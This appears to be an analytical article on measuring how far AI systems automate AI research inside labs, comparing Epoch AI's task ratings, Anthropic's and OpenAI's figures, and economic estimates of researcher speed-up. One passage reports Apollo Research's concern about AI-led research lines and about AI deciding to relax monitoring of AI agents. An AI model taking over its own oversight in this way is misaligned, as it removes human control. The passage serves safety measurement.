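The exposure scores of 2023 depend on whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but these ratings do not measure time saved. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten hours writing a test and now spends one hour closely directing an AI system that writes it. The task rates only 3, although AI has saved 90% of the time. If AI instead writes the test from a one-line request but the researcher needs ten hours to check it, the task rates 4, although AI has saved no time. The steps on the scale also may not be equally large, so an average rating is harder to interpret than a share of hours.

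Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective and the list as a first attempt. It suggests that others could use the list to survey researchers about time savings or to sort records of AI use inside companies. The list is based on how people work today, but AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing a memo for colleagues, and might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research.

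### How the list divides judgement

Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. This is a sensible way to reduce the rounding effect without adding useless entries.

However, the rule makes the list depend on forecasts. Dominski and colleagues told a language model to ignore AI's abilities when it split O*NET's tasks, whereas Epoch AI had to consider them. Someone who expects AI to learn debugging and experiment design at the same time would list them as one task, while someone who expects a five-year gap would list them as two. The rule also gives more entries to tasks that AI could do only in part than to tasks it could do entirely or not at all.

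Epoch AI also divided tasks that require "taste" more finely, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. Taste means a researcher's judgement about what is worth trying, such as whether to scale up a particular training method. Narrower tasks let people disagree about a specific decision instead of about judgement in general, but they also give judgement more weight in any share that counts every task equally.

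Suppose a list has 40 hands-on tasks and 10 judgement tasks, and AI leads 30 of the hands-on tasks and none of the judgement tasks. Judgement takes 10% of researchers' hours, and each hands-on task takes an equal share of the rest. The next table shows what happens when an editor divides the same judgement work into more entries.

| Judgement entries | All entries | Share of entries AI leads | Share of hours AI leads |
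|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 67.5% |
| 20 | 60 | 50% | 67.5% |
| 30 | 70 | 43% | 67.5% |

The share of entries falls by 17 percentage points, although nobody's work has changed. This counting effect makes AI research look less automated. Some readers might want the extra weight on judgement, since judgement could limit progress once AI does most of the hands-on work, but they should choose that weight openly and explain it, because the number of entries an editor finds convenient doesn't measure how much judgement matters.

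A coarser list can have the opposite problem. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released model for mathematics and search, nine of the model's main contributors rated 11 categories of their own work from 1 to 5, then agreed on a level for each. Experimentation and monitoring, a single category, got a 4, as did deployment engineering. Model architecture design and learning algorithm design each got a 2, and the other seven categories got a 3.

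Two of the 11 categories, or 18%, are therefore at level 4. If the team had divided experimentation and monitoring into five categories and rated each of them 4, the share would have been 6 of 15, or 40%. The team's scale differs from Epoch AI's, and people who built a model may overestimate or underestimate how much of the work AI did. Still, like Owen's interviewees, the team saw more scope for AI in carrying out research than in designing it.

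### Scoring one part of the list

Epoch AI defines monitoring runs as watching training and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems and getting the run back on course. A training run can last for weeks on thousands of chips, so a missed fault can waste a lot of money. The example below follows this definition, but the division into five tasks, the hours and the ratings are invented. The hours are what a team would need each week without AI.

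| Task | Hours a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Watching error curves and system alerts | 10 | 4 |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 5 | 3 |
| Restarting the run from a saved copy | 2 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to change the settings | 1 | 2 |
| Deciding whether to stop the run | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | |

A rater who sees only "monitoring runs" has to choose one number for all of this. The rater could reasonably choose 3, because people still make the decisions, or 4, because AI does most of the watching. If the headline figure is the share of work that AI leads, meaning work rated 4 or higher, this choice determines whether the whole task counts toward it.

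| Method | Average rating | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| One task, rated 3 | 3.0 | 0% |
| One task, rated 4 | 4.0 | 100% |
| Five tasks, counted equally | 3.0 | 40% |
| Five tasks, weighted by hours | 3.45 | 60% |

The last two rows use the same ratings. They differ because AI leads two of the five tasks, but those two take up 12 of the 20 hours.

The 60% is the share of hours in tasks that AI leads, and people still supervise those tasks. None of these figures measures the time that AI saves. Weighting tasks by hours also cannot show that a two-hour decision may delay all the other work.

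Researchers who weight tasks by hours have to say whether they mean hours with or without AI. Suppose that, with AI, the team spends 1 hour on watching, 3 on finding causes, half an hour on restarts and the same 3 hours as before on the two decisions. The total falls from 20 hours to 7.5. If researchers weighted the tasks by these new hours, the share of work that AI leads would be 1.5 ÷ 7.5, or 20%, even though the ratings are the same. As AI gets better at a task, people spend less time on it, so current hours would hide much of the automation. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating how long the work would take without AI, but this gets harder as fewer people remember doing it by hand.

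### Anthropic's share of work that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research and found that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures along with measures of how well the company oversees AI agents and how it allocates computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly.

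According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal chat and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. The finest level has 378 categories, about six times as many as the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

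More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and none was at level 5. Since 26% was at level 4, at least 64% was at level 3. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% six months later. That is a large change, but its size partly depends on where the scale separates close direction from supervision. If 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks moved from level 3 to level 4 and nothing else changed, the average rating would rise by only about a quarter of a point.

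A sample taken from records probably also covers some kinds of work better than others. Code and experiments leave long records, but a decision that two people make over lunch may leave none. Judgement could therefore be under-represented in Anthropic's list, while Epoch AI's finer division gives it extra entries. Comparing a share from one list with a share from the other would mix these differences with any real difference in automation.

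An overall share can also hide lines of research in which AI leads every task. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, worry that such work could improve AI systems with hardly any human involvement. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. The company would report 26% whether AI led two or three tasks in every line or all ten tasks in two lines and six elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting the level for each kind of task and flagging any line of research that AI leads throughout.

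They also point out that Epoch AI's list includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit large amounts of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. That decision might take a few minutes a month. Automating it would add almost nothing to the share of hours automated and less than one-sixtieth to the share of tasks, so a company that lets AI make this decision should report that separately.

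### OpenAI's record of what agents write

OpenAI used the same Epoch AI list to sort the output of its coding agents, which write and run software. It measured the output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's report as unusually detailed about the company's progress in automating its own research.

In January 2026, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI found other signs that agents were helping with technical problems. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team had stopped holding its sessions for troubleshooting experiments.

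These figures show how agents' output is divided among kinds of work, but not what fraction of each kind agents do, because the calculation leaves out the work that people do. Tokens per hour of work can also vary greatly. A monitoring agent may produce text all night, while an agent that recommends one of two projects may need only a page.

The next table gives an invented team a 40-hour week of work, measured by the time a person would need without AI.

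| Kind of work | Hours without AI | Hours that AI takes over | Tokens for each of those hours | Total tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 20 | 10 | 120,000 | 1,200,000 | 30% |
| Monitoring runs | 10 | 8 | 325,000 | 2,600,000 | 65% |
| Planning | 10 | 5 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 5% |

AI takes over half of the planning, yet planning accounts for only 5% of the tokens. Monitoring accounts for 65%, although it is a quarter of the week's work. If the monitoring agents wrote reports twice as long, monitoring's share would rise to 79% without the agents doing any more work.

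The minimal fraction of tokens that OpenAI reports for planning could therefore mean that agents do very little planning or that planning needs few tokens. The token data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which supports the first.

Token counts also include in full the work that people would not have done without AI, even though it was not part of the job before. In a survey, Anthropic's employees reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help was of this kind, such as extra tools and exploratory projects. Most also reported that they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, although they used Claude in 60% of it.

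One project can use a very large number of tokens. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Sorting those tokens by type of work would mainly show what that project involved, rather than how the company's researchers spend their week.

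Growth in tokens is no better a measure of growth in work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in the company's research department produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median user in its legal department produced 13 times as many. Some of this increase comes from people switching from chatbots, which answer one question at a time, to agents, which write long sequences of text while they work.

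### Agent time and human help

OpenAI also compared how long its agents run with how long its people work. Before June 2026, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November.

One researcher could reach 3.1 workdays, or 24.8 hours, of agent running time by keeping four agents running for 6.2 hours each. The figure therefore does not necessarily amount to three additional researchers for each existing one, though Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way. If all four agents try the same problem and the researcher keeps only the best answer, three quarters of the running time produces unused work. The figure can also understate the work, because an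 agent might do in ten minutes what takes a person four hours.

Running time also depends on whether the company counts time spent waiting. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. At that rate, a company that counted idle time would report 0.62 workdays of activity as 3.1. Any company publishing such a ratio should say whether it counts idle time.

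Agents' success rates are more informative than their run times. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks that researchers gave to agents, both by outcome and by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

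If agents had succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, they would have done fewer than 30 of those without help. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be less clear-cut than the rest. An intervention can be anything from answering a quick question to redirecting the whole task, so the count does not measure how much time people spent. Human help does fit OpenAI's definition of a research intern, which includes human direction.

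Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's November update gave success rates for each of Epoch AI's task categories, but not automation levels. Anthropic has published automation levels as overall shares, so readers cannot yet compare the two companies on the same measure, even though both use the same list or scale. If both reported, for every category, how many hours the work would take a person, the level of automation and the success rate without help, outsiders could calculate a share of work for each company and see which kinds of research still depend on people.

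## From task data to research speed-up

Ratings and token counts do not measure how much more research a company gets done because of AI. One way to estimate this is to take the amount of code its staff produce and work out how much that code adds to their research. The result depends heavily on how finely the estimate divides a researcher's work into tasks. The same figures from Anthropic give speed-ups ranging from less than 2 times to 8 times.

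### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports how many lines of code its engineers merge, meaning add to the company's shared code. The daily number per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. (The opening of the post gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would make the rise somewhat larger.)

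Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. Treating research as a single activity measured in lines of code would imply that researchers now produce eight times as much. Using OpenAI's token counts as the measure instead would imply that its median research user is 56 times as productive.

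In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked what the eightfold rise implies for researcher speed-up. A speed-up of 2 means that AI is as useful as making researchers without AI twice as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking, writing and coding.

### Coding and other work

Kwa first divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, which was roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked, and that AI does not help with the other half. The simplest production function, known as Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of substitution of 1. It gives

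speed-up = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the growth in code output and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or 2.83. A weighted sum of the kind that exposure studies use would give 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1, or 4.5, because it lets extra code replace any amount of other work.

Nobody has measured the elasticity between coding and other research work, so Kwa also tried other values. This requires two equations:

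*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*]^(1 ÷ (*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Here *U* is the researcher speed-up, *σ* is the elasticity, and *g* is how many times more code a researcher writes in an hour of coding. Anthropic published *M* but not *g*, so Kwa solved the equations for both *U* and *g* at each elasticity. The last column of the table shows what the first equation alone would give if *g* were known to be 8.

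| Elasticity | Implied growth in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up if total code grew 8 times | Speed-up if code per hour grew 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

For elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2, the speed-up stays between 2.75 and 2.91 because two effects nearly cancel. If coding and other work are complements, extra code adds little, so researchers move their time to other work. An eightfold increase in merged code then implies that AI made them extremely fast at coding, which frees a lot of time. If the two are substitutes, extra code adds more, but researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller gain in coding speed produces the same increase.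 Total output is therefore a better starting point than speed per hour, because it already reflects how researchers have reallocated their time.

The cancellation is this close only because code output happened to grow about eightfold. Near an elasticity of 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln *U* ≈ *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)² ÷ 2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The expression in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, which means that *M* is about 7.39. At *M* = 8 it is 0.08, so raising the elasticity by 1 changes the speed-up by only about 2%. Solving the equations for other values of *M* shows how quickly the result becomes sensitive again.

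| Growth in code output | Speed-up, elasticity 0.5 | Speed-up, elasticity 1 | Speed-up, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 8 times | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 16 times | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 32 times | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.0 |

Kwa notes that the trend in output pointed to more than ten times by the end of the second quarter of 2026. If output keeps growing, the elasticity will matter a great deal, and code counts alone will be a much poorer guide to research.

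The eightfold rise also limits how low the elasticity can be. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work (an elasticity of 0), researchers who used their time well would at most double their code output. At 0.3, to produce eight times as much code, they would have to write it 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. But this conclusion holds only if researchers write code because it is worth writing.

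### Two kinds of code

AI probably speeds up some code more than other code, so Kwa next divides coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work. Kwa assumes that AI's speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of its speed-up on low-stakes code. For example, if AI makes someone 27 times as fast at writing a throwaway script, it makes them 3 times as fast at writing code that a large experiment depends on. The elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.5, so more of one kind is a poor replacement for less of the other.

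Suppose that low-stakes code took half of coding time before AI. For total output to grow eightfold, AI must make researchers 22.6 times as fast at low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes code. They would then spend about a quarter of their coding time on low-stakes code, and produce 11.8 times as much of it and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code. Those two figures average 8, but the value of the code grows by less, because the shortage of high-stakes code holds it back:

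2 ÷ (1/11.8 + 1/4.2) = 6.2

The researcher speed-up is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49. Kwa repeated the calculation for other starting shares and got speed-ups from 2.33 to 2.66.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Low-stakes speed-up | High-stakes speed-up | Researcher speed-up, Kwa | Researcher speed-up, code weighted by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
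| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

Kwa's formula gives the two kinds of code equal weight however much time each took, which is the same mistake as counting every entry on a task list equally. If researchers divide their time well, as the rest of the model assumes, someone who spent 90% of coding time on low-stakes code must have valued it more than equal weighting implies. The last column instead weights each kind by its share of coding time before AI, which gives a range of 2.40 to 2.76. The conclusion hardly changes, but the speed-up now rises with the low-stakes share instead of falling.

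AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten open-source developers' completed changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long on issues where they could use AI as on issues where they couldn't. Kwa takes 1.83 as the central estimate but calls it sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. The model with two kinds of code then gives a speed-up of 1.84 to 2.08, or 1.92 to 2.06 with time weights.

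That correction may be too large for Anthropic. Its output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa argues that most of the growth after late 2025 should be real, because AI was already writing most of the code by then and newer models are not much wordier. However, researchers who produce code too fast to read it may not notice when it becomes bloated.

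### How much the assumptions matter

The share of time that researchers spent on coding affects the result more than the elasticity does.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Speed-up from 8 times the code | Speed-up from 4.4 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| One half | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the one-half figure. Owen's eight interviews with researchers are not enough to determine whether coding takes one third or two thirds of their time. This assumption moves the speed-up from 2 to 4 without any correction to the code count.

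The share also depends on what counts as coding. Kwa includes code review, but Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as staff produce more code. If writing code took 30% of the week and reviewing it took 20%, and AI raised output eightfold for writing but only twofold for reviewing, the Cobb-Douglas speed-up would be 8^0.3 × 2^0.2, or 2.1, instead of 2.8. The finer division lowers the estimate in this example because the eightfold gain applies only to writing.

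The assumption that researchers divide their time well is harder to check. People may write more code because it has become fun, or because their employer encourages them to use AI. Suppose a survey found that Anthropic's researchers now spend 70% of their time coding. In Kwa's model, this would imply an elasticity of 1.5 and a speed-up of 2.86. But the elasticity could instead be 1, with researchers coding more than is useful. Code output would still be 8 times its old level, but other work would have fallen to 0.6 times its old level, and the speed-up would be the square root of 8 × 0.6, or 2.2. Kwa suggests refining the estimate by measuring how staff spend their time, but that would not distinguish between these two cases.

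Some of the extra code may exist only because it takes so little effort to write. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time before, so counting them as four years of output would overstate the gain.

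Kwa's model already allows for some of this, because each extra line is worth less when code and other work are complements. Kwa also sets a floor on the value of such code. If AI speeds up a task less than 25-fold and people still choose to do it, an hour of doing that task by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour spent on their usual code. A floor that low leaves room for a large correction.

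Kwa's last assumption, that AI helps only with coding, makes the estimate too low. If AI also multiplied the output of other work by 1.3, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The same help would raise the 1.84–2.08 range to about 2.1–2.4, roughly cancelling the correction for wordier code.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers a speed-up of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a speed-up of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, the square root of which is about 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. The average covers anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months, so it can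 change when different people start or stop coding.

Rush's objection seems strong, because two corrections already bring the estimate close to 2, and any further discount for low-value code takes it below 2. Kwa's central figure of 2.5 covers only coding agents, so it is hard to reach unless the corrections for wordier code and for low-value code are small.

### From researchers to the pace of AI progress

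Faster researchers do not speed up AI research by the same factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa borrows a formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), in which Ryan Greenblatt estimates that

research speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a researcher speed-up of about 3.5. The labour exponent of 0.55 is Greenblatt's judgement, and he also finds 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, research would be 2.07 or 1.37 times as fast, so the choice of exponent alone can determine whether the pace doubles.

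Greenblatt adds a step that Kwa leaves out. Greenblatt estimates that research produces only about two thirds of AI progress and that the rest comes from using more computing power to train models. A research speed-up of 1.77 would therefore make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3). The next table applies both steps to each way of dividing the same code data.

| How the estimate divides the work | Researcher speed-up | Research speed-up | Overall AI progress |
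|---|---|---|---|
| One activity | 8 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding and other work | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Two kinds of code and other work | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| The same, allowing for wordier code | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.3 |

Only the first row is above 2. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-caused doubling of the pace of AI progress as a sign of dangerous acceleration. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgement. The lower three rows are consistent with this, so the amount of code can rise eightfold while the pace of progress rises much less.

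Kwa does not find the lower figures reassuring. The company's threshold includes only the acceleration that AI causes, but computing power is also roughly tripling each year. By the same formula, that growth alone multiplies the pace of research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and researcher speed-up reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast by the time the threshold was met.

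### What Anthropic's staff estimate

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

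The code data would also give 4 if coding had taken two thirds of researchers' time. But staff may have been answering a different question. Greenblatt distinguishes speeding up everything a person does from speeding up the work they are doing now, which may include tasks they chose because AI is good at them. METR (2026) surveyed developers and its own staff, who reported a median threefold rise in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold rise in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew that earlier self-reports had been too high.

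The poll figures have also risen quickly. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median answer from Anthropic's researchers in February was 2 for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Todd doubts the absolute size of these answers because the surveys are informal and people who use AI the most are more likely to respond. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview speeds up researchers by a factor of about 1.55, which would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

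Anthropic concluded in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview that overall progress was less than twice as fast, even if the fourfold estimate was correct. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain in researcher output about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold, while Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3-fold. If progress rises with a fixed power of researcher output, Anthropic's figure implies a power of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic has not published the model behind its figure, so outsiders cannot tell why its estimate of researchers' influence on the pace is so much lower than Greenblatt's.

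### Measuring progress directly

Anthropic also tracks the pace of progress without using data on people's work. It combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one capability score and checks whether the score is rising faster than before. In April, the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which model Anthropic took as the start of the recent period. After interviewing the staff involved, Anthropic attributed the faster improvement to advances that people had made without much help from AI, but it kept the details confidential.

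According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed its August 2026 risk report, later models have stayed on a line parallel to the old trend, so Anthropic describes the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time event. This is evidence against a large and growing acceleration, but the score is probably too noisy to detect an acceleration of 1.3 to 1.5 times, given how much the April figure depended on the starting point. A steady trend can also hide a contribution from AI. Anthropic believes its use of recent models has been a key factor in keeping up the current rate, which might otherwise have slowed.

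The same system card still finds no sustained doubling caused by AI. Anthropic was less confident in its August risk report than in earlier ones, because of "early signs of potential acceleration" and because its models now do too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to be informative. METR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspects that the fourfold estimates for Mythos Preview were too high, but expects the newer model to make researchers more productive than Mythos Preview did. It did not estimate by how much. Anthropic cautions that its indicators lag, so a very recent acceleration would be hard to measure.

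## Errors in figures from AI labs and how to check for them

A task-based measure can track automation inside an AI lab over time if the lab doesn't change the list of tasks, the hours used to weight them or the standard for "automated". This is hard, because AI changes both what researchers do and what they find impressive. Some of the resulting errors make a lab look more automated than it is, and others less. The lab has no reason to expect them to cancel out, so it has to check for each one.

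### Lists that go out of date

Researchers stop doing some of the tasks on a list and take up others that are not on it. Suppose a researcher has four tasks of equal size and AI leads one of them, so the automated share is 25%. If an editor deletes that task from the list because nobody does it by hand any more, the share falls to 0%, although AI does as much as before. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in staff surveys, where people may not report a gain on a task they no longer see as part of their job.

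Leaving new tasks off the list usually overstates the share of tasks that AI leads, because much of the new work consists of directing AI systems and reading their output, which people mostly do themselves. Suppose a researcher had four tasks, one of them led by AI, and has taken on a fifth of this kind. AI now leads one task in five, or 20%, but the old list still gives 25%. A lab can find missing tasks by looking for hours that fit no entry, and outdated ones by looking for entries that take up hardly any hours.

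The work behind an O*NET task entry can also change while its wording stays the same. METR (2026) gives the example of Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that Claude raises productivity by about 17%, based on an 80% time saving on the O*NET tasks people use it for. METR thinks the figure is probably too high, because people may shift towards the requests that Claude speeds up most. A translator might use Claude for many short paragraphs that nobody would have paid to translate before. The time saved on those paragraphs does not apply to the translator's old work under the same entry.

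For speed-up, METR shows that an old list and a new one give a lower and an upper limit. The calculation for any mix of tasks is

speed-up = hours the mix takes without AI ÷ hours it takes with AI

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer does four documents and eight code changes a day. The old mix of tasks takes 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, a speed-up of 1.33. The new mix takes 12 hours without AI and 8 with it, a speed-up of 1.5. The gain in value is somewhere between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, the gain is 1.41.

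The gap between the limits widens when AI makes one task much faster. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The speed-up is then 1.67 on the old mix of tasks and 3 on the new one, and the gain in value is 2.24. The new mix may include what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick.

These limits hold if people choose their tasks well and judge correctly how much AI helps with each. METR notes that the order can reverse if they do not. It also points out that labs have no standard way to divide time into tasks, so two labs with identical work could calculate different limits.

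### Effort moving to the work that AI does worst

As AI takes over some tasks, people spend more of their time on the rest. Anthropic expects its staff to move from writing code to reviewing it, and from running experiments to deciding which ones are worth running. Weighting tasks by current hours therefore understates automation, as in the example of monitoring runs. The error grows as AI improves, so the weighted share of work done by AI can stay flat or fall while AI does more of the work. A lab should suspect this error when its ratings of individual tasks rise but the weighted share does not.

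Weighting by hours from a fixed earlier period solves this problem, but the resulting share can still understate the effect of automating the last human tasks. Suppose AI leads the work that took 95% of a lab's hours in that period, and people only choose the direction of research, which took the other 5%. Chan and colleagues point out that one remaining human activity could hold back the whole process. Automating it might speed up progress enormously, yet the share would rise only from 95% to 100%. A lab with a share near 100% should name the tasks that people still do and report on each one.

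New tasks are also evidence of how automation is progressing. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) suggest watching whether further progress keeps requiring researchers to take on new kinds of work that are hard to automate. If it does, people may continue to have a place in AI research. A lab that adds such tasks to its list without recording when and why loses this information.

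### Raters who change their standard

People often rate a new model too highly at first. Anthropic describes several early claims by staff that Claude Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When it followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, which is closer to a 3 than to a 4 or 5 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

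Chan and colleagues warn that later ratings may instead be too low, because people may get used to their AI tools and expect more before they call a gain meaningful. Ratings can also shift when a lab uses a language model as its rater and upgrades the model, because newer models tend to give higher exposure scores.

Changes in how a company runs a survey can look like changes in opinion. Of the 18 respondents to Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as happened after the survey about Claude Opus 4.6, but this time it did not follow up. A reader who compares the two surveys therefore cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

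The clearest sign that raters' standards have changed is that they score old work differently than before. A lab can test for this by mixing work from six months ago into the current batch without marking it as old.

### A small and varied staff

In a survey of 18 people, one person changing their answer moves the result by almost 6 percentage points. If Anthropic's respondents had been a random sample of a large staff, one "yes" in 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to 27%. This error can raise or lower the estimate, and it can make the results of small surveys swing widely from one round to the next.

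Hiring can also change a lab's average when nobody's work has changed. Suppose AI leads 40% of the work of 20 engineers and 10% of the work of 20 scientists, for an average of 25%. If the lab hires 20 more engineers who use AI as much as the first 20, the average rises to 30%. Averages of code per person, such as the one Kwa used, have the same weakness. An overall figure that changes while each team's figure stays the same is a sign of this problem. Reporting figures by team, or holding the mix of teams fixed, removes it.

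### Self-reported gains

The best evidence that people misjudge their own gains comes from a METR trial in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

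| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gap of 39 percentage points between the developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect is still relevant to any survey of AI users. But it comes from one small group, and METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people using the same measure.

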